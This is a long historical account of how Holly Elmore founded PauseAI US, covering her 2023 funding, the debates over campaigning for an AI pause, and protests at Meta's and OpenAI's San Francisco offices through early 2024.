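# The founding of PauseAI US: from Holly Elmore's activism in 2023 to a separate nonprofit in 2024

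## How Holly Elmore moved from animal welfare research to campaigning for an AI pause

PauseAI US is an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded and runs it. She registered it in California on 24 January 2024, after about nine months of organizing as an individual. It is part of PauseAI, a movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in May 2023, but it is legally separate from the international organization, PauseAI Global. Supporters want a pause for many reasons, including lost jobs, copyright and deepfakes. Elmore wrote in a 2024 fundraising post for PauseAI US that her chief fear is existential risk, the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its own future.

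Elmore uses the word "pause" more strictly than most people do. In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview with The Inside View, she defined it as an indefinite, global halt to training AI with significantly more resources than the systems of the time had needed. Below, "Pause" with a capital P has this meaning.

Before 2023, the people who worried most about this danger rarely took it to the public. Many of them belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. They concentrated on alignment, the technical problem of building AI systems that do not come into conflict with people. Elmore heard their arguments for about ten years as an EA organizer but did not work on the problem herself. In 2026 she told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that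 she had once asked why nobody talked to ordinary people about it. The answer was that the idea was too weird and would put people off, and that the community had better fix the problem itself.

### The open letter, the polls and the start of PauseAI

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 weakened that answer, and an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 weakened it further. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Well-known researchers and businesspeople signed the letter. Elmore thought it was imperfect and wanted a much longer halt, but she credited it with making the risk a mainstream subject.

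Pollsters then asked Americans what they thought. Elmore relied on these results in her writing of 2023:

| Poll of US adults | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | The week after the letter | A pause on AI research, in several wordings | 58–61% in favor |
| Rethink Priorities, repeating YouGov's poll | 2023 | The same | 51% in favor |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | Released 11 August 2023 | Worry about extinction from machine intelligence | 76% worried |
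| | | Should development go slowly and deliberately? | 82% yes |
| | | Can technology executives regulate themselves? | 82% said no |
| A later poll | 21–27 August 2023 | A six-month pause | 58% in favor |

Only the earliest of these could have influenced her change of work, because she had left her job before the August figures came out. The lowest number came from her own employer, Rethink Priorities.

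People disagree about how much such majorities matter. One reader of her later essay pointed out that almost half of American adults had also told pollsters they would ban factory farming, with no sign that they would vote that way. This reader thought it was better to ask where AI ranked among the issues that decide people's votes. A survey researcher replied that the farming result was unusually fragile, since support fell to about 15% when his team ran its own version of the poll, and that high support in a poll is not meaningless in general. His reply seems right, and the polls were good evidence that people would listen to a campaigner, but they were much weaker evidence that anyone would act.

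Meindertsma founded PauseAI two months after the letter. Elmore met him on Slack, but she did not mention him or his movement when she applied for funding that July. She was still presenting herself as a lone organizer who might start something of her own.

### Her earlier career, and why she left it

Elmore began a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard in 2013 and helped run the university's EA groups from 2014 to 2020. She described both in a funding application on Manifund, a website where donors choose among proposals. During her doctorate, two advisors left, so she had to change laboratories and projects, and she was very sick for a year. By the end she doubted that she wanted an academic career, and she persuaded her committee to accept a "minimal dissertation" so that she could leave sooner with the degree. As an organizer she had started a podcast and a career-advising fellowship,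 and had failed to arrange a partnership with Harvard's center for practical ethics. She thought her colleagues would remember her mainly for being steady, because she did the paperwork and staffed the activities fairs in years when little else was going on. She saw herself in "a similar anchor role" for a movement to stop AI development.

She then joined Rethink Priorities, a research organization with roots in EA, to study the welfare of wild animals. The useful questions were more sociological and journalistic than biological, which she had not trained for. In a public exchange in 2023, she said she had lost confidence that improving wild animal welfare was tractable, and that even the best interventions she had studied did far less good than work on farmed animals. She also said her work there had not been unusually impactful within its field, and that she expected her manager to agree.

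Elmore chose to leave her job in animal welfare research some time between April 2023, when she first worked on AI, and 7 July, when she wrote about the job in the past tense. In the Manifund application, she cited her doubts about wild animal welfare and the sudden public interest in a pause, which had inspired her. In a comment beneath it, Elmore (2023) gave the more combative reason that both technical and policy specialists in AI safety "were biased against political advocacy" and that someone without ties to them had to do it.

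In later accounts, she said she had expected to volunteer for a campaign led by someone else, but found none. She told The Inside View that other people "weren't as into it" as she had expected, so she ended up doing it herself. Two years later she gave Shapira much the same account, saying that she saw a huge opening but no enthusiasm among effective altruists or in the neighboring rationalist community, and so started her own project. In *Holly Elmore*, a profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, she wrote that after the letter she saw an approach "that wasn't being tried".

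These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the July comment, Elmore wrote that she had begun by "looking for ways to contribute to pause efforts", as a prospective volunteer would. By the time she asked for money, she had been looking for about three months and had good reason to present herself as a founder. The later versions leave out that she was already losing faith in her old field when the letter appeared, which probably made it easier to give up a salary for a campaign that did not yet exist.

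### The application of July 2023 and the money that followed

Elmore asked donors on Manifund for $85,000 to cover six months. Of this, $50,000 was for her salary, which was based on the cost of living in the San Francisco Bay Area and included about $10,000 for self-employment tax. She also budgeted $10,000 for travel, $10,000 for events, local transport, supplies and "bureaucracy fees", and $15,000 as a buffer. She wanted the funding so she could get oriented, support people already working on AI policy, and "possibly found an org in the next six months".

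Her plan centered on the "medium-information voter". Environmentalism, she argued, draws its political power from people who are not experts but understand the main issues, join organizations and vote accordingly. AI safety had no such people. She thought alignment was too intricate to entrust to them, but she trusted them with the message "pause until it's safe". Her ideas for reaching them included an online forum, press articles, demonstrations, local politics and "stunts", such as suing AI companies for building weapons of mass destruction.

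Elmore openly acknowledged that she lacked expertise in machine learning and AI safety. She did not think the question of whether to wait depended on technical details, except possibly hardware overhang. Others had doubts about her record. After a newsletter promoting the proposal called it "stellar", a reader and self-described fan of hers objected to the hype. He expected her mostly to fail, because most advocacy does, but he agreed that the newsletter's author would probably still consider the grant reasonable a year later. Elmore took no offense and partly agreed with him about her research.

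The proposal also faced a legal difficulty because Manifund is a 501(c)(3), a type of American charity that can take tax-deductible gifts but may do only limited lobbying. On 7 July Elmore rewrote the proposal to include only activities that such a charity could fund. The same day, she said publicly that she worried political advocacy might make the whole project ineligible.

Meanwhile she was living on a one-time gift from Greg Colbourn, a donor pursuing his own moratorium project. The gift covered two months of expenses. She had also opened a GoFundMe page, *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, which had raised $7,356 of its $10,000 goal from 33 donors by January 2026.

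A much larger sum came from Lightspeed Grants, a quick-funding program with a short application form and a deadline of 6 July 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which published the program's results beside its own, listed $88,900 for the "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement", $69,900 of it in a first tranche. That is slightly more than Elmore had asked for on Manifund, and about twelve times what the crowdfunding brought in. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies whose work she wanted to halt.

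Elmore's campaign was meant to depend on ordinary voters, but it began with a grant from one rich man. In the same round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also listed $30,000 for Colbourn's moratorium project and $20,000 for PauseAI. The three grants together made up about 1.4% of the $9.62 million that Lightspeed recommended, which gives some support to Elmore's complaint that funders neglected this kind of work.

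### The case for going to the public

Elmore made her argument at length in September 2023, in an essay for the EA movement's online forum, which was holding a week-long debate about pausing AI. She began with history, writing that campaigners had helped to end slavery in the United States, win women the vote, bring in Prohibition and make drunk driving shameful. She granted that cause and effect are hard to prove in such cases, and that some of these changes may have been unwise. She claimed only that advocacy sometimes works, and she thought that was enough reason to try it when the stakes were so high and so few people were doing it.

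Next she considered how public support could help. Voters could push legislators to act and give them cover against industry lobbyists. Outside pressure would also help people who were already working with the companies. The Alignment Research Center, for example, a nonprofit that tested new models for dangerous abilities, depended on the companies for access. If the public were alarmed enough, Elmore suggested, the companies might beg to have their models tested. She thought catastrophe might be five years away, so even clumsy regulation could help by causing delay. She cited an estimate that American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment.

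The essay centers on a distinction Elmore took from animal advocacy, between the inside game of seeking change through private access to officials and companies and the outside game of putting public pressure on them. The Humane League negotiates welfare commitments with food companies, and it does better because more radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere also put pressure on the industry by breaking into farms and filming what they find. AI safety had developed when the subject sounded like science fiction, so it had only an inside game. Elmore thought this had left the field too close to the industry. In her July comment, she had reported that several people told her they were afraid to displease the AI companies, in case the companies stopped cooperating with them. She also thought outsiders were baffled that anyone would help build a technology they believed might kill everyone.

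Finally, she defended "Pause" as a demand. She argued that a slogan has to be short and hard to misread, while "Align AI" needs a long explanation and "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A pause would also shift the burden of proof from critics, who at present have to show that a system is dangerous, to companies, which would have to show that it is safe before building it. Elmore considered a pause feasible for the time being because frontier training needs enormous computing power, one company, Nvidia, sold nearly all the chips, and only a few developers could afford them. Even if no government adopted it, the demand would shift the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable to propose, and make milder rules look moderate.

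Some readers rejected the point about the burden of proof. One observed that societies have usually regulated inventions only after the harm was visible, as with asbestos and leaded gasoline, and that American law has required drug makers to prove safety only since 1938. Others answered that builders of bridges and houses must satisfy inspectors first. The disagreement depends largely on whether people could recover from the first serious harm from AI. Elmore, who told The Inside View that "the next warning shot is the shot," doubted that they could.

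### Hardware overhang and the timing of a pause

Elmore treated hardware overhang as the most serious technical objection to a pause. If governments cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model, chips will keep getting cheaper and accumulating, and researchers will keep finding training methods that get more out of each chip. When the cap ends or someone breaks it, the next large training run will benefit from all of that progress at once. Capabilities could then jump much further in a single step than they would have without the pause, perhaps past the point where anyone could respond.

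At the time, the research group Epoch estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.32. Together, these trends made a given result about 3.3 times cheaper each year. If both continued through a two-year pause, the same budget would go roughly eleven times as far at the end of it. A real pause would probably slow both trends, since fewer people would be paying for the research, but it would not stop them unless governments restricted the research too.

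Elmore took all of this seriously and allowed that an overhang could conceivably make a Pause too dangerous. She replied that alignment was not on course to succeed without extra time, and that governments could reduce the jump by controlling chip production or by letting the cap rise on a fixed schedule, an idea she credited to the researcher Jaime Sevilla. In the Manifund application she had added that policing algorithms would be harder than policing chips, though not impossible, and would be easier to imagine once the idea of a moratorium was familiar. Her replies depend on a judgment about which risk is larger, but she did not estimate either.

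Another contributor to the debate drew a different conclusion from the overhang and argued for a conditional pause. Developers would continue until standard tests showed that a model had some dangerous ability, such as copying itself and operating without human help, and would then stop until they could show that the risk was under control. By then, safety researchers would have more powerful models to study and the evidence of danger would be clearer, so a pause would be easier to win and keep. Elmore thought the plan required knowledge nobody had, both of when models would become dangerous and of how long it would take to build political support. She also thought a pause that began right at the point of danger would leave no margin for a breach. She had reason to distrust the tests too, because people had told her they feared the companies that supply the models.

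### Moderate proposals, honest debate and looking good

Many of Elmore's critics shared her fears about AI but worried that protests would undermine the people already working on the problem. One asked whether Microsoft's executives would have signed the May 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI if protests had begun six months earlier. Elmore answered that a radical flank makes moderates look reasonable. An animal campaigner described the opposite experience. When he told people he wanted to ban fur farming, they often objected to thrown paint and opened cages, though his organization had never been involved in either. Elmore replied to a similar point by saying that people believe they hate PETA, the provocative animal rights group, "while updating in their direction". Neither side had measured the effect for AI, although one participant proposed an experiment to do so.

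In the same exchange, Elmore said she would start with friendly tactics and hoped they would be enough. She ruled out violence but declined to rule out other hostile tactics in the future. Her questioner said her answer left him more worried than before.

One objection to campaigning was that it teaches people to think like publicists and spoils their judgment. Elmore's position on honesty was narrower than her critics sometimes assumed. She believed that campaigners could present the case for a Pause truthfully in simple terms but could not do the same for alignment, so she proposed to campaign only for a Pause. She conceded in the Manifund application that there "may still be many toxic effects" from bringing the issue into politics. Her essay gave the hypothetical example of Donald Trump endorsing "Pause AI" and his opponents turning against it overnight. She saw a broad coalition as the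 only sure protection, and expected AI to become a partisan issue whether or not she campaigned.

The contributor who favored a conditional pause made the argument that is hardest to answer from within Elmore's own theory. The contributor argued that public pressure makes companies work on looking good. The best alignment research is technical and hard to explain, and much of it happens inside AI companies, so a company worried about its image might replace its safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. Politicians would also be tempted to put appearances first, as they had been when they banned plastic straws. The contributor called pressure's ability to get things done a huge advantage, but still opposed seeking it.

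Elmore had listed the same mechanism among the benefits, writing that companies might adopt stronger safety measures for the sake of their public image. Both therefore expected companies to respond to public opinion, but they disagreed about what there was to lose. The contributor valued the safety work inside the companies and wanted to protect it. Elmore thought this work had already made the people doing it dependent on the industry, and she wanted rules that would bind the companies whatever their motives. The contributor did soften on one point, welcoming the protest against Meta that Elmore organized that September, because earlier protests had singled out the companies that took safety most seriously.

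## The protest at Meta's San Francisco office in September 2023

The earlier protests had targeted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and one of them was planned for San Francisco. *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) announced a protest at OpenAI's headquarters on 18th Street, starting at 1 PM on 20 May 2023. The organizers wanted an international summit on AI safety and hoped OpenAI would support a pause, though they said they had "a lot of respect" for the company's work. They did not give their names, describing themselves only as people concerned about AI safety, and wrote that theirs would be the first protest in history on the subject.

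Elmore told The Inside View that the Meta protest was the "first AI safety protest in the US or first Meta one", but the first part is wrong if the earlier OpenAI picket took place. PauseAI later included the picket in a list of its past protests, along with one at the UN building in New York on 3 June. The list marks two other events, including the Meta protest, as "not officially PauseAI", but not the picket, so PauseAI evidently regarded the picket as its own. The list is thin evidence that the protests happened, since it has no turnout figures and somebody could have compiled it from announcements. Still, at least one American protest probably came before Elmore's, so only the second part of her description is safe. The picket's organizers also seem to have been wrong about being first, because the list includes a protest at Google DeepMind in London that started a day earlier.

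Elmore said the Meta protest was the first she had run. She also recalled that nobody else in the Bay Area had been willing to campaign in public. However, if the May picket went ahead, a few people had been willing to do so, at least briefly.

### "Irreversible proliferation"

In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) invited people to protest at Meta's office at 250 Howard Street at 4 PM on a Friday. She demanded that Meta stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights, take the risks of AI seriously, and take responsibility for harm its AI systems caused. She did not ask Meta for a Pause.

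Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever has them can run and alter it. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers the weights of LLaMA, its family of language models, and within weeks someone leaked them online. In July, Meta announced that its next model, Llama 2, would be free for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). OpenAI had once been similarly open, but had since decided that this was "just not wise".

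The danger Elmore saw comes from how developers make language models safe. They first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to refuse dangerous requests, a step called safety fine-tuning. OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their leading models on their own servers and let people use the models only through an API, so the companies could filter requests and answers, and change or withdraw a model if something went wrong. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without filters and train it a little more until it stops refusing. If the developer later discovers that the model is dangerous, it cannot recall the copies.

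The press release for the protest, published by insideHPC as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), added that Meta had also released a base version of Llama 2 without safety fine-tuning, so people who wanted an unrestricted model had no safeguards to remove. Elmore had not known this until a commenter told her. The release warned that language models could already scale up phishing, suggest cyberattacks and help plan biological attacks, and would get better at all of these. Elmore wanted governments to regulate AI like medicines or airplanes. She contrasted this with a view she attributed to Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, that people need not worry about bad actors having powerful AI because good actors would have it too.

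### The afternoon at 250 Howard Street

Elmore chose the hour so that protesters could talk to Meta's employees as they left work. She described the event as peaceful and conversational, with people sharing their views on a public sidewalk. She planned to lead a group over from Berkeley, after a party to make signs, and let people sign up on Facebook, which Meta owns. (She noted that she liked the irony.)

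One commenter asked whether any AI researchers worked in that building, but Elmore did not address the question in her reply. The same person suggested that she rehearse conversations with people playing Meta employees, and that protesters with AI doctorates mention them on their signs. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, warned that when protesters once gathered outside a firm where he worked, managers suggested that staff leave by a side door, and he did.

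Elmore, who organized the protest, told The Inside View that 25 people came. Her interviewer remembered about ten but said he had not counted. No independent count is known. DailyAI reported that one banner read "Don't open source doomsday". It also mentioned a website where the protesters quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, playing down the risks of releasing models.

The protest got a lot of attention for its size. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported on it, and Elmore said she almost couldn't handle the press interest. She suspected that many journalists already had things they wanted to say about Meta and that the protest gave them an occasion. Some asked her about other ways the company had annoyed people. She concluded that reporters find a dispute with a company easier to follow than a general appeal to governments, which was a reason to choose OpenAI as a later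 target.

### The case for open release, and Meta's policy since

An IEEE Spectrum passage quoted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* also reported that supporters of openness argued it is the only way to ensure trust in the technology. If a company keeps its model secret, outsiders have to take its word for how the model was built and behaves. Commenters on Elmore's announcement added that open weights give safety researchers better models to experiment on, and that free models reduce the leading companies' income.

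DailyAI's report includes no reply from Meta to the protesters. The closest Meta came to replying was six months later, when Meta (2024) told the US government that there was "a risk/reward tradeoff" in releasing AI technology and that it was "not dogmatic" about open source. It also argued that the United States would gain if developers around the world built on American models. That summer Zuckerberg defended open release in a public letter. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group ControlAI, said the letter showed a disregard for basic security. When the danger is catastrophic, Miotti said, an attacker has to be lucky only once, while defenders have to be lucky every time. Time reported that Zuckerberg also responded to the fear that open weights would help China, writing that most technology companies could not protect their weights from Chinese spies anyway. This argument is reasonable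 for a rival government, but it is much weaker for criminals and terrorists, who would struggle to steal weights but can easily download them.

Meta has since released the weights of some models and withheld those of others. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. The blog post *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (Bender, 2026) contrasted this with Zuckerberg's earlier praise of openness. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model for personal computers. The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay warning against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI, according to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026). On 13 October Meta began selling access to the more powerful Muse Wonder. TMTPost's *Meta推出新模型Muse Wonder，扎克伯格称跻身AI前沿* took the launch as a sign that open models were no longer Meta's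 priority. Two days later Meta released the weights of a large model that can run on two desktop computers, according to its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Meta still releases weights, but now charges for its best models. There is no sign that the protest influenced this. The company gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public, but Elmore's complaint in 2023 was that anyone with the weights can remove such training.

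### How precise a protest has to be

The highest-voted reply to Elmore's announcement came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. He thought organizers had to be especially careful with their words because protests were adversarial and prone to backlash, and he objected to two of the words Elmore had used.

Ngo first objected to the word "unsafe". Elmore had called Meta's current models "fundamentally unsafe", but Ngo thought they were nowhere near as dangerous as the systems that AI safety researchers feared. Many people already dismissed those fears because existing models seemed harmless. He advised her to protest against the policy of releasing weights, because of what future models might be able to do. When Elmore replied that the models were unsafe now and would be more so later, he answered that she was using one word for two very different claims. He expected the Llama models released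 so far to do more good than harm. He feared that in five or ten years, people proposing laws against existential risk would have to answer for a record of false alarms.

Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, doubted that the public would notice the difference. He argued that most people would come away thinking the company's AI work was bad, and that this was enough to put pressure on it. Precision mattered later, he thought, when drafting laws or negotiating with companies. His own campaigns had won detailed policies with much vaguer protests. He also thought that leaving out present harms could provoke its own backlash from people who regard extinction as a distraction from those harms. Another commenter replied that polls already showed many voters were open to the extinction argument, and that a campaign built on lesser harms might win rules that addressed only those. Johnston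 saw including those harms as coalition-building. If people worried about copyright helped to pass a law that made companies meet a long list of conditions before releasing a model, the law would also give more time to deal with the larger danger.

A commenter named Simeon doubted that any social movement had ever been well calibrated, meaning no more confident than its evidence allowed. He cited Henry Spira, an animal campaigner he considered personally very thoughtful, who had used messages with little nuance. Simeon guessed that alarmism had helped the climate movement, even though it left many people with mistaken beliefs, and he thought this was tolerable as long as moderates kept debating the details elsewhere.

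Johnston and Simeon may well be right about what the public notices, but neither answered Ngo's worry about the record a movement leaves behind. His wording is also more consistent with later developments. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* described an industry that expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. That expectation is a reason to have opposed the policy in 2023, but it fits poorly with the claim that the models of 2023 were already fundamentally unsafe.

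Ngo's other objection was to a demand that Meta "stop free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community". Elmore had pointed out that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open source, said the Llama models did not meet it. She was right, since Meta's license required the largest companies to pay and barred developers from using Llama to train other models, as TechYes (2023) explained. But Ngo called the demand disingenuous, because Elmore wanted Meta to be much less open than it was.

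Ben West, another commenter, defended Elmore by arguing that if Meta falsely claimed to be curing cancer, people could fairly object to the goodwill it gained, even if their own preferred policy would cure no cancer either. Byrnes then argued that if Meta gave in and made its models fully open source, the protesters would have to say that this was even worse, and onlookers would wonder what was wrong with them. West found this persuasive. Even Johnston had agreed with Ngo on this point, arguing that a vague message can still push in the right direction but that this one pushed in the wrong direction. Elmore conceded that the point was "maybe too subtle for a protest" and removed it two days before the event.

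### Doubters who planned to go

Some people questioned the choice of Meta as a target. One commenter argued that the other three leading AI companies were racing to build godlike systems while talking about safety, whereas Meta dismissed the danger but lagged behind. He suspected that effective altruists disliked Meta because the other three had hired so many of them. The contrasting view was that Meta deserved a protest because it took safety least seriously.

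Others said they would attend despite serious reservations. Matthew Barnett was "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now", but he opposed open weights. He did not think the Llama models were dangerous, but he expected that if Meta kept releasing its models, terrorists would eventually use one, and that a single biological attack would probably outweigh all the good the releases had done. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that a model trained on text, without data from real laboratories, would help a terrorist no more than Google did.

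Linch, whose work included making grants, was unsure whether the protest would do good or harm. He thought most healthy movements had some public protest, and that he was too inclined toward balance. He also thought he was less likely than most people in his position to get a job at an AI company or in government AI policy, so he had less to lose by going. Since some of his funding probably came indirectly from Meta, he wanted to counteract any bias this had given him.

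Barnett could support the protest because Elmore had asked for so little. He could not have supported a demand for a Pause. However, the narrower demand proved much harder to explain.

### Elmore and Miles after the protest

Elmore described that difficulty in a conversation with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety and had also attended the protest. The organizer, jacobjacob, published it in October 2023 as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Elmore had thought "Meta, don't share your model weights" was a simple message. Some people found the tone too much like activism, others found it too technical, and someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly claiming that foreign companies could not match Meta's models. She was much more comfortable with "pause AI until it's safe".

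Miles had carried a sign that said only "Careful Now", partly because he was not sure what else so short he could fully endorse. He felt it was almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Elmore replied that a slogan can be true without being specific. She said people who hear "Pause AI" mostly learn that AI is dangerous and that something can be done about it, so a campaigner who is certain of the direction can still be unsure of the details.

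They also disagreed about which arguments to use. Miles is optimistic about most technology, which he thinks generally gives people more of what they want. He fears artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can do, because it might pursue goals of its own. He did not want campaigners to mix this danger with complaints that would apply equally to the internet. He said that if you make three arguments, your opponents can answer the weakest and appear to win. Elmore accepted that debates work this way but was not convinced that campaigns do, since people have many reasons to want a Pause.

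Miles and Elmore disagreed most deeply about how campaigning affects the people who do it. Miles compared careful thinking to making semiconductors in a clean room, and politics to mud wrestling. He worried that people who argue to win end up believing their own exaggerations, and he did not trust himself to switch between careful thinking and politics. Elmore thought people could switch, and that rationalists were often paranoid about it. She also rejected others' suggestion that protesting was corrupting because it was too much fun. She said it had not been fun, mainly because her own community resisted it and open-source developers had been "pretty nasty". Many people had told her how she should have run the protest, but none of them were willing to run one.

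Miles partly came around to her view. By the end he accepted that pausing would be better than not pausing, though he was still unsure that campaigning for a pause would help. He also came to suspect that rationalists' reluctance even to consider advocacy was a failure of rationality. He wanted somebody to do the work, though he still didn't want to do it himself.

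## Protests under the PauseAI name, October 2023 to May 2024

Elmore's second protest took place in a San Francisco park on 21 October 2023, three weeks after the one at Meta. It was part of an international day of protest that PauseAI had called before the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Elmore told The Inside View that official statements about the summit had alternated between emphasizing safety and reassuring industry, and that the protesters wanted governments to stick to safety.

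The organizers gave three counts of the countries taking part. On 12 October, Miller, Elmore and joepio (Meindertsma's username) promised seven in *The International PauseAI Protest* (2023). A press release (PauseAI, 2023) named eight, with one city in each: San Francisco, London, The Hague, Jerusalem, Melbourne, Ottawa, Berlin and Copenhagen. *TOMORROW* (Elmore, 2023), posted the day before the event, listed seven locations in six countries, leaving out Jerusalem and Berlin and adding Boston.

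Elmore's list is the most believable, because every place on it had a sign-up or event page and she recalled a few months later that there had been seven protests. But no independent report confirms all seven, and a small gathering in Berlin or Jerusalem could have gone unrecorded. PauseAI expected the day to be the largest protest ever for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin", though earlier ones had been small. No turnout figure for San Francisco is known.

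The protesters wanted policymakers to ban companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argued that restrictions had to apply before training began, because a new capability is hard to contain once it exists. They asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, and they asked summit guests to put safety ahead of economic growth. Matt Clifford, who was organizing the summit for the prime minister, had already said that a pause "would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls". Elmore had hoped the governments would agree to go no further than GPT-4, but they did not.

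### Protesting without being sure

Miller, Elmore and Meindertsma promoted the day with a post that consisted almost entirely of open questions. They answered only one with confidence, saying that the risk from AI was unacceptable if development continued as it was. Whether a pause would reduce that risk depended largely on what alignment research needed. If researchers mainly needed time, a pause might be worth the danger of a hardware overhang. If they needed more advanced models, the overhang might cause them to miss the stage when their work would be most useful.

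They then separated the value of a pause from the value of campaigning for one. The campaign might make companies try harder on safety even if a pause was a bad idea, or turn companies against the whole subject even if a pause was a good one. They asked whether protests would make AI a partisan issue, and whether employers would discriminate against people who had protested. They also asked whether a movement made up mostly of effective altruists would deplete EA's political capital even if it did not use the EA name.

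Near its end, *The International PauseAI Protest* considers whether weighing consequences is the wrong approach and people should simply say what they believe. It suggests that the protests might be less about a pause than about telling the world how serious the risk is, and that "Pause AI" might be the most accurate short way to say so. Elmore had made much the same argument to Miles.

The public announcement was less careful. The organizers said that the destruction of humanity "not only seems possible, but also likely", citing average estimates that ranged from 14% to 40%, all below 50%. This was not an encouraging sign for the post's question of whether an activist movement could maintain high standards of reasoning.

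### Why Elmore chose OpenAI next

Elmore thought the October protest was less successful than the one at Meta. She had prepared for another rush of journalists, but fewer came than she expected, though the protesters' orange shirts got a little more attention online. She suspected the novelty had worn off. She also thought the story was harder to follow than a dispute with one company, because people in a California park were showing solidarity with people elsewhere about a meeting in a third place.

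"I have not cracked what makes the media interested," Elmore told The Inside View, and the two events differed in too many ways to settle the question. She still chose OpenAI for the next protest, partly to have a clear opponent again and partly because it was the leading developer.

Elmore also hoped to influence OpenAI's employees. She said she knew people there who would never have taken the job if it had carried a social stigma. They were well paid, did interesting work and were treated as heroes. She thought that losing that admiration might change the minds of a few who were undecided, and make it harder for the company to recruit. Her interviewer doubted this, because OpenAI's staff had just seen a huge number of people on Twitter cheer for their chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board tried to fire him. He thought a few protesters might only make them angry. Elmore agreed that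 her disapproval would not outweigh all that, but she thought her small group had more influence over employees than over most other things.

### OpenAI and the Pentagon, February 2024

Elmore was planning a general protest when OpenAI gave her a specific grievance by changing its usage policy, the rules for customers of its public services. Until 10 January 2024, the policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people, but dropped the general military ban. A spokesperson said the company had wanted a clearer document, and later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI was also discussing tools to reduce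 suicide among veterans, according to Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects*.

PauseAI (2024) announced that the protesters would demand that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and accept no military clients. Elmore made this the "small ask" of the protest, alongside the "big ask" of a Pause. Small asks seemed performative to her because she expected companies to refuse them, but they made her look reasonable to the people around her.

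The protest began at 4:30 PM on Monday 12 February, nineteen days after Elmore registered PauseAI US. Her co-organizer was Sam Kirchner, who led a group called No AGI. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office, opposing military AI and AGI* put the crowd at "dozens" and described protesters pleading with engineers to quit their work on advanced AI. Elmore would accept artificial general intelligence (AGI) once it was safe, but Kirchner thought nobody should build it at all, partly because people would lose the meaning they find in work. He preferred research on emulating human brains.

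Bloomberg, ReadWrite and The Decoder (*Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*) also covered the event. The coverage fits Elmore's guess that reporters want a company to write about, although OpenAI's military work was already in the news and would also have drawn reporters.

### The dispute over the Pentagon message

The specific grievance also led to the most serious complaint about any of these protests. Elmore's first announcement said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out its mission and principles, when it had changed only its usage policy. Elmore said she had confused the two terms while drafting and was horrified when she noticed, because the mistake made the company look much worse. She spent hours correcting it and told the protesters.

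The day after the protest, Mikhail Samin, who had attended with his own sign, argued in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024) that the corrected message was still misleading. He accepted that the charter error was an honest mistake. But he objected that the announcement mentioned the Pentagon without mentioning cybersecurity or veterans, so people assumed OpenAI was working on weapons. Three participants told him they were surprised to learn the details, and he said three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they feared the technology might be helping Israel. He also argued that a policy for customers had never stopped OpenAI from making a separate agreement with the military.

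Oliver Habryka, who had gone to one of Elmore's earlier protests, did not attend this one for similar reasons. He compared the usage policy to a website's terms of service, which bind the users and not the owner, so he did not think OpenAI had broken a commitment. He also did not want his presence at a "Pause AI" event to count as support for an unrelated demand about the military.

Elmore first answered that she had made a mistake and that the word "deception" was hurtful. She then conceded that she had not expected readers to think of weapons, and that she would have removed the language about hypocrisy if she had been thinking clearly. Samin said he had warned her on 31 January, while Elmore said she had found his criticisms too confusing to act on. She still stood by the demand itself, arguing that cybersecurity was "a foot in the door" for more military work later.

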